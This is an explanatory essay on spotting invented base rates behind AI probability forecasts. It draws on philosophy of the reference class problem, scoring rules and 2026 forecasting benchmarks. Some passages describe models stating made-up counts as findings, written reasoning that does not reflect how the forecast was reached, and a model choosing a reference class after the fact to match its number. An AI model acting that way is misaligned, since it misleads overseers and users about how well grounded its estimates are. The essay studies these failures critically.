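# Detecting invented base rates behind AI probability estimates

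## What a base rate is and what it means to invent one

A base rate is the share of cases in a group in which a given outcome occurred. Before considering what is special about an election, a lawsuit or a building project, forecasters look at how often similar cases had the outcome in question. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this taking the outside view. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much the same when people ask them for a probability. They often supply the base rate themselves, and the wording is the same whether or not anyone has counted the cases.

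In a made-up example, a city is building a rail line, and someone asks a model whether it will open on time. The model gives a probability of 22% and explains that 9 of 41 comparable lines opened on time. Those 41 lines are the reference class, the group of cases the model compares the new line to. The base rate is the share of them that opened on time, which is 9/41, or about 22%. Another forecaster might pick a different group, such as only underground lines, and get a different rate. Philosophers have long argued about whether any one group is the right one.

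Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so measuring it takes many forecasts. Suppose the model gives each of 50 rail lines a 22% chance of opening on time. If 11 of them do, or 22%, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 20 do, or 40%, its estimate was far too low.

The Brier score puts a number on the error of each forecast. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, write it as

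Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the rail line opens late, the 22% scores (0.22 − 0)² = 0.0484. If it opens on time, the score is (0.22 − 1)² = 0.6084. A model that gave 22% to two lines, one of which opened on time, would average 0.3284, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. The explanation plays no part in either measure. A model could delete "9 of 41" from its answer and keep the same score.

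### How a model arrives at a probability

A model can produce a probability from memory without showing any working. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines what happens inside models when they rate their confidence in an answer. It reports that the model forms the rating while generating the answer, before anything has signalled that a rating will be needed, and retrieves it later. Confidence in an answer differs from a forecast of an event, but the finding makes it plausible that a model can settle on a percentage before producing any explanation for it.

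Before giving a probability, a model often writes out its reasoning, which may include naming a reference class and going through the considerations on each side. Cao and colleagues studied agents, which are models that search and use tools over many steps, and found that even these often list their evidence, weigh it in prose and attach a probability at the end. This leaves it unclear how the number follows from the evidence.

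A model can also look for cases and count them, but only if it has tools. Without them, it has only its training to draw on. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built from 1,568 settled questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 18.8 million dated news articles. The environment hides everything published after the date of the forecast. Twelve models forecast 230 of the events, once without tools and once with the means to search, read articles and run Python code. The tools lowered the Brier score of all 12, with GPT-5.5 going from 0.698 to 0.564. (These scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so on a yes/no question they are twice what the formula above gives.)

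Cao and colleagues went further and made the agent show its working. Their system, AuditForecast, first has the agent choose a quantitative model, fetch the inputs for it and compute a starting probability in code. It then converts this probability to odds and multiplies them by a factor for each further piece of evidence. In the specimen, 9 lines on time against 32 late gives odds of 0.281. If the agent learned that construction was ahead of schedule and gave that a factor of 2, the odds would become 0.5625 and the probability 36%. A reader can redo every step, but the factor is still the agent's judgement. On questions about stock prices, an AI judge rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. The starting probability is also not always a base rate. For nearly all of the stock questions, the agent calculated it from an assumed distribution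 of prices without counting any past cases.

It is less clear whether explicit arithmetic makes forecasts more accurate. Cao and colleagues got a better Brier score with their odds calculation (0.0764) than when the agent combined the same kind of evidence in prose (0.0815), but they tested only 37 events. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) revises its probability after each step by generating a new one, and an explicit Bayesian calculation did worse than these revisions.

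### Prompts that ask for a base rate

Base rates appear in models' explanations partly because people ask for them. Research on human forecasters recommends starting from a base rate, and designers of forecasting prompts have copied the advice. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tells the model to act as a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate forecasts, and to begin by looking for comparison classes and how often such events occur. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). One prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events before anything else. It improved the Brier score by 0.011, a difference too small to tell from chance. The prompt didn't include a record of past events, so any frequency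 a model gave either came from its training or was invented.

Ye and colleagues' prompts include a step headed "Set the outside view first" and warnings against making things up. The prompt for models without tools includes the line "Do not invent specifics you do not have". The version with tools tells the model to skip a computation if it would need to invent the inputs. Both give a formula for turning a count into a probability. With k events in n years and t years left, the chance of at least one more is 1 − exp(−kt/n), so three events in ten years, with one year to go, gives about 26%. The result is the same whether the 3 was counted or invented, so the prompt also includes the warning "a guess run through a formula is still a guess". The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) similarly restricts the model to numbers it found in the evidence.

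Such warnings may not work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which a question asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for a date only if it knew the answer. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Real counts can also be hard for a model to reach. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had won prizes in a tournament. One builder complained that models would mention data that would be nice to have and then "just didn't get it". Some of the data was in interactive dashboards that search tools do not index, and some was on sites that restrict automated access. Several builders had their bots start from a human crowd's forecasts or betting market prices, which Dhawka and colleagues discuss under the heading of base rates. These may be good starting points, but a market price is other people's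 forecast, not a share of counted cases.

Evaluators can add to the problem by giving credit for invented base rates. The rubric in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) marks "base-rate anchoring" as present when the reasoning refers to a baseline probability or a typical frequency. A phrase like "rare event" is enough, so an invented frequency would also count. The rubric is meant to detect patterns of reasoning, not to judge their quality.

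### Four origins of a base rate

The same words, "9 of 41 comparable lines", could have quite different histories.

- A counted base rate is one that others can re-derive from identified cases or a published table. The model has found a transport ministry's list of 41 lines with planned and actual opening dates, and 9 of them opened by the planned date.
- A recalled base rate comes from the model's training, with no source consulted. A review of rail projects in the training data reported 9 of 41, and the model reproduces the figure, correctly or not.
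- An estimated base rate is a guess that the model offers openly as a guess: "perhaps a fifth of such lines open on time".
- An invented base rate is one that the model presents as a finding although no count known to the model or its sources supports it. The model writes "9 of 41", and no such set of 41 lines exists.

A reader can recognize only the estimate from the text alone. The other cases all appear as "9 of 41", and the reader would have to check the sources to tell them apart. Recall and invention are the hardest to distinguish, because a model may have retained the gist of a review, that most rail lines open late, and filled in the 9 and the 41 itself.

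A base rate can also be partly invented. The model may have found a real list of 41 lines but made up the 9 without checking the opening dates. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a related error, in which a model cites the right dataset but gives the wrong figure. In its example, a model puts Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. The numbers may also be real but belong to a different class, as when 9 of 41 road tunnels opened on time and the model reports them as rail lines.

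Whether the model used the base rate is a separate question from where the base rate came from. In the specimen, the fraction and the probability agree to the nearest percentage point. We would expect this equally if the model started at 9/41 and made no adjustment, or if it reached 22% after reading about construction delays and then supplied a fraction to match. In the second case, the model did not use the base rate, even if all 41 lines were real. A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when researchers removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt, changes in the written reasoning only weakly tracked changes in the probability.

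### Accuracy and grounding

A base rate is grounded if it rests on a real count that others can check. A base rate can be grounded, accurate, both, or neither. The two properties are easy to confuse because we hope that checked figures are usually more accurate.

| | Good guide to this rail line | Poor guide to this rail line |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | A public list shows 9 of 41 lines on time, and the new line faces similar conditions. | The list is correct, but the new line is already finished and has passed its safety tests. |
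| Not grounded | The model made up 9 of 41. A later count finds 12 of 55, which is also 22%. | The model made up 9 of 41. A later count finds 30 of 55, or 55%. |

*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, an article by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes a real case in which a counted pattern misled an agent. The Council of the EU had amended its Iran nuclear sanctions in February, April, July and September 2025. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 95% probability to at least one more amendment between 15 October and the end of the year. None came, and the forecast's Brier score was 0.9025. The agent had the dates right, but the September package was a comprehensive overhaul ahead of a mid-October deadline and left little to amend. The agent's own research contained these facts.

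An invented figure that happens to be right is harder to catch, because people have no reason to check it. It is also little evidence that the next figure the model invents will be right. Giving a figure without grounding is not always a fault, though. When a model writes "perhaps a fifth", the reader knows that the figure doesn't come from a count and can give it less weight.

### Why a specific figure matters to overseers

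An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to rely on a model's probability, such as an evaluator, an auditor or an ordinary user. "9 of 41" and "perhaps a fifth" give an overseer nearly the same number, but "9 of 41" invites more trust. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people hear 50 or 65 as approximate, whereas a number like 52 implies precision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues. Volunteers thought that people who answered geography questions with more digits (20.85 miles instead of 21) were more confident, and in a price-guessing game they preferred advisers who suggested $63 to those who suggested $60. Precision can work as a cue to expertise unless it seems unwarranted, according to *cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. A bare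 "21.95%" for a rail line might well seem unwarranted, but "9 of 41" probably won't, because the fraction appears to show where the precision comes from.

Detail in general seems to have a similar effect. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two AI answers they found more trustworthy, and many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer or more detailed.

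Giving the job to another AI does not remove the difficulty. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and varied the statistics that one source offered. Some were impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. Impossible statistics still increased that source's influence on the models by about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet the models almost always spotted the flaw when they reviewed the claim with the too-narrow margin on its own. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), 12 models decided whether to commit themselves on 24 market events. They committed 24.5% of the time with no data, 37.6% with a panel of true figures and 36.8% with a panel of invented ones. Neither experiment used an invented base rate, but one such as "9 of 41" would probably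 have a similar effect.

People disagree about what would make the specimen's 22% well founded. Many philosophers hold that the choice of those 41 lines as the comparison group can be challenged, however carefully someone counted them. Forecasters tend to judge the 22% by the results of many such forecasts and care little about the reasons given for it. Actuaries would weight 9 of 41 by how much data is behind it. A fourth view, which draws on research into models' written reasoning, is that 9 of 41 supports the 22% only if the model actually used it to reach that figure.

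## Why philosophers say no reference class is simply given

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined an Englishman, John Smith, who has consumption (tuberculosis) and is wondering whether to go to Madeira. In Venn's invented figures, nine out of ten English people who live there come to harm, and nine out of ten people with consumption benefit. Smith belongs to both groups, so he can't decide from these figures whether to go. English people with consumption might almost all die in Madeira or almost all recover, and either result would fit both figures.

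Smith belongs to countless other groups too, because each of his attributes defines one. *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage in which Venn concludes that assigning Smith to a class is "to a great extent arbitrary". Venn meant that logic alone does not determine the class, though he thought some classes were more useful than others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this difficulty the problem of the reference class.

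The problem threatens the distinction between counted and invented base rates. Suppose the 41 rail lines in the specimen come from a transport ministry's list. Someone at the ministry decided that trams belonged on the list and airport shuttles did not, and another official might have listed 60 lines. A model that writes "41 comparable lines" without consulting any list also depends on a judgement about what is comparable. A sceptic could say that people make up all reference classes, and that the model was only less careful than the ministry. "Invented" would then be a matter of degree, and it would be unclear what a test for invented base rates should detect.

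### Narrow classes run out of cases

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin 2010, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*). Venn had said much the same. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members, and at some point the loss of data outweighs the closer resemblance.

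Suppose the ministry's list is real, the new line will be underground and driverless, and its contractor has built one such line before.

| Reference class | Opened on time | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines on the list | 9 of 41 | 22% | 12% to 37% |
| Underground lines | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8% to 50% |
| Underground, driverless lines | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| Underground, driverless lines by this contractor | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 79% |

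The last column, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with each count. By the bottom row, almost any rate is compatible. If we required a match on every attribute of the new line, the class would contain only the new line, which hasn't opened yet.

Larger classes give more precise estimates, but precision grows only with the square root of the number of cases. In Franklin's example, 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video went through a red light, so the estimated probability that the defendant's car did is 90%. The same formula gives an interval of 70% to 97%. With four times as many cars, 72 of 80, the interval would be 81% to 95%, about half as wide. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. Actuaries have a formula for blending a narrow class with a broad one.

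Reichenbach's rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as in Madeira. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. The crowd included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. The class of Canadian scouts is narrower, but Alfred is its only member.

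(These particular numbers do settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers unless one person was both, and only 10 people paid, so Alfred must have paid. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

### A problem for every theory of probability

Philosophers used to see this as a problem for frequentism, the theory that a probability is a relative frequency in some class. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of the other main theories face the same problem.

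The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. If the rail line can open on time or late, the probability of "on time" is 1/2, but adding "never opens" as a third case makes it 1/3. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence we include. The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and the same project is an instance of many set-ups, such as a rail project, an underground rail project, and an underground rail project in a city with an election coming.

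Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then 22% and 90% are equally acceptable, and it is hard to see why anyone should rely on either. Hájek calls such versions "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why probability should guide what we do. Subjectivists who add that beliefs should follow known frequencies have to say which frequencies. The same argument has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed treating a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations matter in the individual case.

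Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is that an event seems to have no single probability, only a different one for each class. Hájek's answer is to accept this. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability, P(A | B), as basic. The line then has one probability of opening on time given that it is a rail line and another given that it is an underground line. These do not conflict, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

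Hájek concedes that there is still an epistemological problem of which of these probabilities to act on. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adds that even specifying the reference class may not determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of person.

If Hájek is right, "22%" is incomplete until someone says what it is conditional on. "9 of 41 comparable lines" supplies that condition only if "comparable" identifies a definite group.

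### Rules for choosing a class

Several philosophers and lawyers have tried to improve on Reichenbach's rule. Wesley Salmon wanted a class that needs no further narrowing. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, builds an account of explanation on statistical relevance, where an attribute is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. A class is homogeneous if no relevant attribute divides it. In symbols, with A for the class, B for the outcome and C for any further attribute,

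P(B | A and C) = P(B | A) for every C.

The class of rail lines would be homogeneous if every way of splitting it, such as into underground and surface lines, produced equally punctual groups.

Homogeneity can't require the rate to stay the same under every split, because splitting the lines into punctual and late ones always changes it. Salmon therefore needed to restrict which attributes count. Even with a restriction, there are too many possible splits to check, and Roth and Tolbert note that no finite amount of data could confirm that a class is homogeneous. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, considers the more radical objection that the only homogeneous classes may be those in which every member has the attribute or none does. If every delay has a cause, some set of causes separates the late lines from the punctual ones, and the only probabilities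 left are 0 and 1.

Henry Kyburg tried to work with the statistics people have. Kyburg and Teng (2009), in *Evidential Probability*, start from the ideas that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event should take account of everything we know about it. Kyburg's system expresses each statistic as an interval. Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. In simplified form, his rules are that a narrower class overrides a broader one that contains it if their intervals conflict, and that otherwise we should use the tightest interval.

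In the table above, the interval for underground lines (8% to 50%) contains the interval for all lines (12% to 37%), so the two don't conflict and we would use all 41 lines. If 8 of the 13 underground lines had opened on time, their interval would be 36% to 82%. That conflicts with 12% to 37%, so we would use only the underground lines. A narrower class replaces a broader one only when it has enough data for their intervals to conflict.

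The rules help little when neither class contains the other. Franklin repeats an example about Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Kyburg's answer would be an interval from 1% to 99%, which doesn't overstate what we know but is nearly useless. The rules also require us to know which classes contain which. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a first computer implementation of the system and asks how much of the system is necessary and how much is "philosophical fat".

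In court, each side has a reason to prefer a particular reference class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to estimate her risk before the spill from women under 50 with no family history of cancer, which makes the estimate low. The defendant points out that she smokes, which would put her in a class with a higher risk.

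Cheng's solution is to treat the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. A curve that passes close to every data point will predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise. A very narrow class has the same fault, while a very broad one ignores real differences. Statisticians have formulas for striking the balance. One that Franklin mentions is Akaike's information criterion:

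AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates we estimate and L is the probability of the observed data under those rates. A lower AIC is better. A single rate for all 41 lines gives an AIC of 45.2. Separate rates for underground lines (3 of 13) and surface lines (6 of 28) give 47.1, so we shouldn't split the lines. If the counts had been 8 of 13 and 1 of 28, separate rates would give 30.0, and we should split them.

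The method can only compare the classes it is given, so it cannot find the best possible one. Cheng thinks this is enough in court, where each party proposes a class and the jury only needs to know which is better. A user reading a model's forecast normally sees only the class the model named, with no opposing party to propose another.

Franklin thinks Cheng's approach is workable but prefers the simpler method of finding the attributes that correlate with the outcome, dropping the redundant ones, and using the class of cases that share the rest. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. It used the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also had a day job as a toll collector, but there was no reason to think that was relevant. Franklin admits that the class may be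 too small to use, and that combining broader classes that give different estimates, as in the case of Jones, is an unsolved problem.

### Making many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert agree that statistics can't solve the reference class problem for a single case, but they argue that the problem eases when a model makes many predictions. More predictions might seem to make it worse, because if each one depends on an arbitrary choice, two hospital models could fit the records equally well and still disagree about thousands of patients.

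A model is ε-consistent with a class if its average prediction for the class is within ε of the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose two models pass this test on every class anyone has thought to check, but often disagree by more than ε. These disagreements form two new classes, one where the first model gives the higher number and one where the second does. At least one of these classes is large enough to test, and the two models cannot both be right about it.

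For example, suppose two models forecast 1,000 building projects, and for 100 of them one model gives a 20% chance of finishing on time while the other gives 50%. However many of those 100 finish on time, at least one model will be off by 15 points or more. If 45 do, the first model was 25 points too low. Raising its predictions for the group to 45% lowers its Brier score on those projects by 0.0625 and leaves the two models only 5 points apart.

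A procedure called Reconcile repeats this until the models rarely disagree. Each correction lowers a Brier score by an amount on the order of ε³, and no Brier score can fall below zero, so the process has to stop. Roth and Tolbert state the guarantee as follows. With probability 1 − δ, the final models differ by more than ε on no more than a share ε of cases, and neither has a worse Brier score than it started with. If ε and δ are both 0.05 and the starting Brier scores are at most 0.1, they calculate about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases. (The calculation leaves out constant factors, so these are orders of magnitude.)

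This result is strong for hospitals and insurers but weaker for the kind of forecast in the specimen, because nobody has data on 34,000 rail lines. The method also assumes that the data come from the same population as the cases to predict. Models can also agree without being informative, as two models that give 22% to every project would. Reconcile uses only predictions and outcomes, so it would treat a model that invents its base rates like any other.

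Höltgen goes further and says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then turns the simplified description into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably after describing her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looking up the rate. Other doctors could have used other categories. For Höltgen, none of the resulting numbers is *the* risk, and there is no need to look for it. Höltgen instead judges a method by whether it is calibrated on the set of events we care about, meaning that its predictions for the set add up to the number of events that occur.

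This seems right about what probabilities are, but the problem of choosing a class returns as the problem of choosing the set on which predictions should be calibrated. An insurer can name its set, but a patient deciding about one operation may not have an obvious one. Höltgen accepts that a handful of grave decisions is too small a set to expect calibration on. The account also gives base rates no special status, so if a model's invented figures led to predictions that were calibrated on the right set, they would be as useful as figures from real counts.

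### Which questions have factual answers

The sceptic's argument shows that we can dispute whether a reference class is a good guide to the case at hand, but it doesn't follow that we can dispute everything about the class in the same way.

| Question about "9 of 41 comparable lines" | What would settle it | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the class have a membership rule? | Criteria that two people could apply and get the same list | Nothing says what makes a line comparable |
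| Do the cases exist? | The names of the 41 lines | Only 25 lines meet the criteria |
| Is the count right? | Planned and actual opening dates | 12 of the 41 opened on time |
| Is the class apt? | Argument, and evidence about what delays rail lines | The new line differs in ways that matter |

The top three rows are matters of fact, and only the last is about aptness. An invented base rate fails at least one of the top three unless the model happened to guess right. FutureSearch described an agent that expected another amendment to the Iran sanctions. That agent had its dates right and went wrong only on aptness.

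Venn's example depends on this distinction. Smith faces a puzzle because both statistics are true, and Venn stresses that they do not contradict each other. If someone had made up the figure for the English, there would be no puzzle, because Smith would have only one statistic. The rules for choosing a class also require real data, since Kyburg's intervals, Akaike's criterion and Reconcile all take counts or recorded outcomes as input. They can help us choose between the ministry's 41 lines and another official's 60, but they can't be applied if the 41 lines don't exist.

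The sceptic could reply that the factual questions also require judgement. Someone has to decide whether a line counts as on time if it opens a day late, or if half the stations are still closed. But once they write the decision down, others can apply it. The remaining borderline cases might turn 9 into 8 or 10, but they won't produce 41 lines where there were none. Aptness is also partly factual, since we can measure whether underground lines run late more often than surface lines. The boundary between fact and judgement is therefore not perfectly sharp, but it is sharp enough to distinguish a debatable list from one that nobody has.

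Failing to define a reference class is a different error from miscounting its members. If a model's estimate refers to "comparable lines" and nothing determines which lines those are, there is no correct count to check its figure of 9 against. Asking the model for criteria afterwards may not help much, because it can invent those too, but an overseer could at least apply them to real rail lines.

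### Picking the class that suits the conclusion

A base rate can be factually correct and still mislead, because someone chose the reference class for the answer it gave. Cheng expects lawyers to do this. Each will propose a plausible class, since jurors would see through an absurd one, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan. Jurors' intuition will then be of little help in choosing between the classes. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng's full essay, warns that without a principle for choosing, statistics become "manipulable" and lose the objectivity that made them attractive as evidence.

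Someone with only a little freedom to choose the reference class can often find a flattering one. Suppose that 22% of rail lines open on time whatever their type, and that an advocate for the new line can look at ten separate groups of eight lines, such as those in coastal cities or those with private funding. The chance that any one group shows at least half its lines on time is about 8%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 55%. If one does, the advocate can truthfully report that at least half of eight comparable lines opened on time.

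Counting the eight lines again would not expose this. An overseer would need to know which other groups the advocate had looked at, or try some other groups themselves. The same applies to a model with search tools that settles on a probability and then looks for a reference class that matches it. Its base rate would come from a real count but would be poor evidence for the probability.

Users of the forum LessWrong use the term "reference class tennis" for a debate in which each side answers the other's reference class with a better-sounding one. In a 2021 post there, *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" beyond counting similar cases to include extrapolating trends, deferring to majority opinion and distrusting claims that sound weird. Some of these may be good methods, but evidence for one doesn't automatically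 support the others. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and say which method they were using. The advice also applies to prompts, since a model told to start with the outside view could comply by citing a trend or a consensus, without naming a reference class or counting any cases.

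## The case for judging forecasters by results alone

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. It was no longer clear what the word "expert" meant, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock went on to run forecasting tournaments, which offer a way to find out who is right. The organizers ask everyone the same questions, record each person's probabilities, and score those probabilities once the outcomes are known.

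On this view, forecasters with good scores on enough questions don't need to explain themselves. The 22% estimate for the rail line is well founded if it comes from a source with a good record, whether or not the 41 lines exist. People often can't say how they reached a judgement, and a fluent explanation can persuade without being true. A score is harder to fake than an explanation, and anyone can recompute it without knowing how the forecaster works.

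### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Judging forecasters by results alone requires a score that nobody can expect to improve by misreporting. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

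q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on the answer. The term before it is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when forecasters report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 22% expects a score of 0.1716 from saying 22% and 0.1860 from saying 10%.

Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, someone who believed 22% would expect a penalty of 0.22 + 0.56p and would minimize it by saying 0%. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 1% as for 49%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that several papers on AI forecasting have reported accuracy anyway.

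A proper score rewards honesty only about the number, not about the 41 lines offered in support of it.

### AI forecasters against skilled humans in 2026

By this standard, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters by mid-2026. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model.

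On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which the institute considers a better test of judgement than the questions it generates from statistical series. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

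The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare the combined fresh forecasts of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores from the tournaments so far.

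| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring comparison covered 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The summer gap was even more consistent with chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

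Metaculus published the winning bot-maker's description of the spring bot, but declined to attribute the bot's performance to any part of it. Someone who judges forecasters by results alone wouldn't mind, because the bot forecasts well and the tournament doesn't need to establish why. Whether writing out base rates improves scores is a separate question.

### Where a good score can come from

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the parity announcement, pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the concern is reasonable.

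In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices their forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Epoch AI explains that on the benchmark's Brier Index, a perfect score is 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters, at 75.6, and Cassi's system, at 76.6, came closest to demonstrably beating it. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it.

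A forecast copied from a market price can still be good. But a city asking about its own rail line probably has no market price to give the model, and the baseline models' scores suggest that some models would do much worse without one.

Paleka and colleagues describe other ways to get a misleading score. Researchers often test models on past questions, because waiting for new events takes months. A model's search tool may return pages that were edited after the event. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. In one published set of questions, at least 10% were trivial to answer for this sort of reason. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, notes that several papers claiming that models beat superforecasters relied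 on tests with past questions. Live tournaments avoid these leaks because they ask about events that haven't happened yet.

Contests can also reward gambling, even with a proper score. The Brier score, for example, gives forecasters a reason to be honest if they want the best expected score, but not if they only want to win. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss, with every answer "yes" under one winner and "no" under the other. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who treats one candidate as certain to win scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time, and with enough gamblers one of them will almost certainly finish first.

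### Calibration without knowledge

In a hypothetical series of building projects, every fifth one finishes on time. A forecaster who hasn't noticed the pattern uses the share of earlier projects that finished on time as the probability for each new one. After 100 projects this is 20 of 100, or 20%. After 104 it is 20 of 104, or 19.2%, and after 105 it is 20% again. For projects 101 to 200, every forecast falls between 19.2% and 20%, and exactly 20 of the 100 projects finish on time. The forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated despite giving nearly the same forecast for every project.

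According to Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a course on forecasting, if we judge forecasters by their record and treat the events as interchangeable, the best forecast is a fixed function of past rates (*Every Day You See One More Card*). Scoring therefore encourages forecasters to rely on those rates, and they can do so with a real, counted base rate without understanding the case.

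The Brier score does distinguish this forecaster from someone who knows the pattern. The running frequency scores about 0.16 on those 100 projects, while correctly answering 0% or 100% for each project scores 0. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% each to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is more useful but worse calibrated. The second forecast has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

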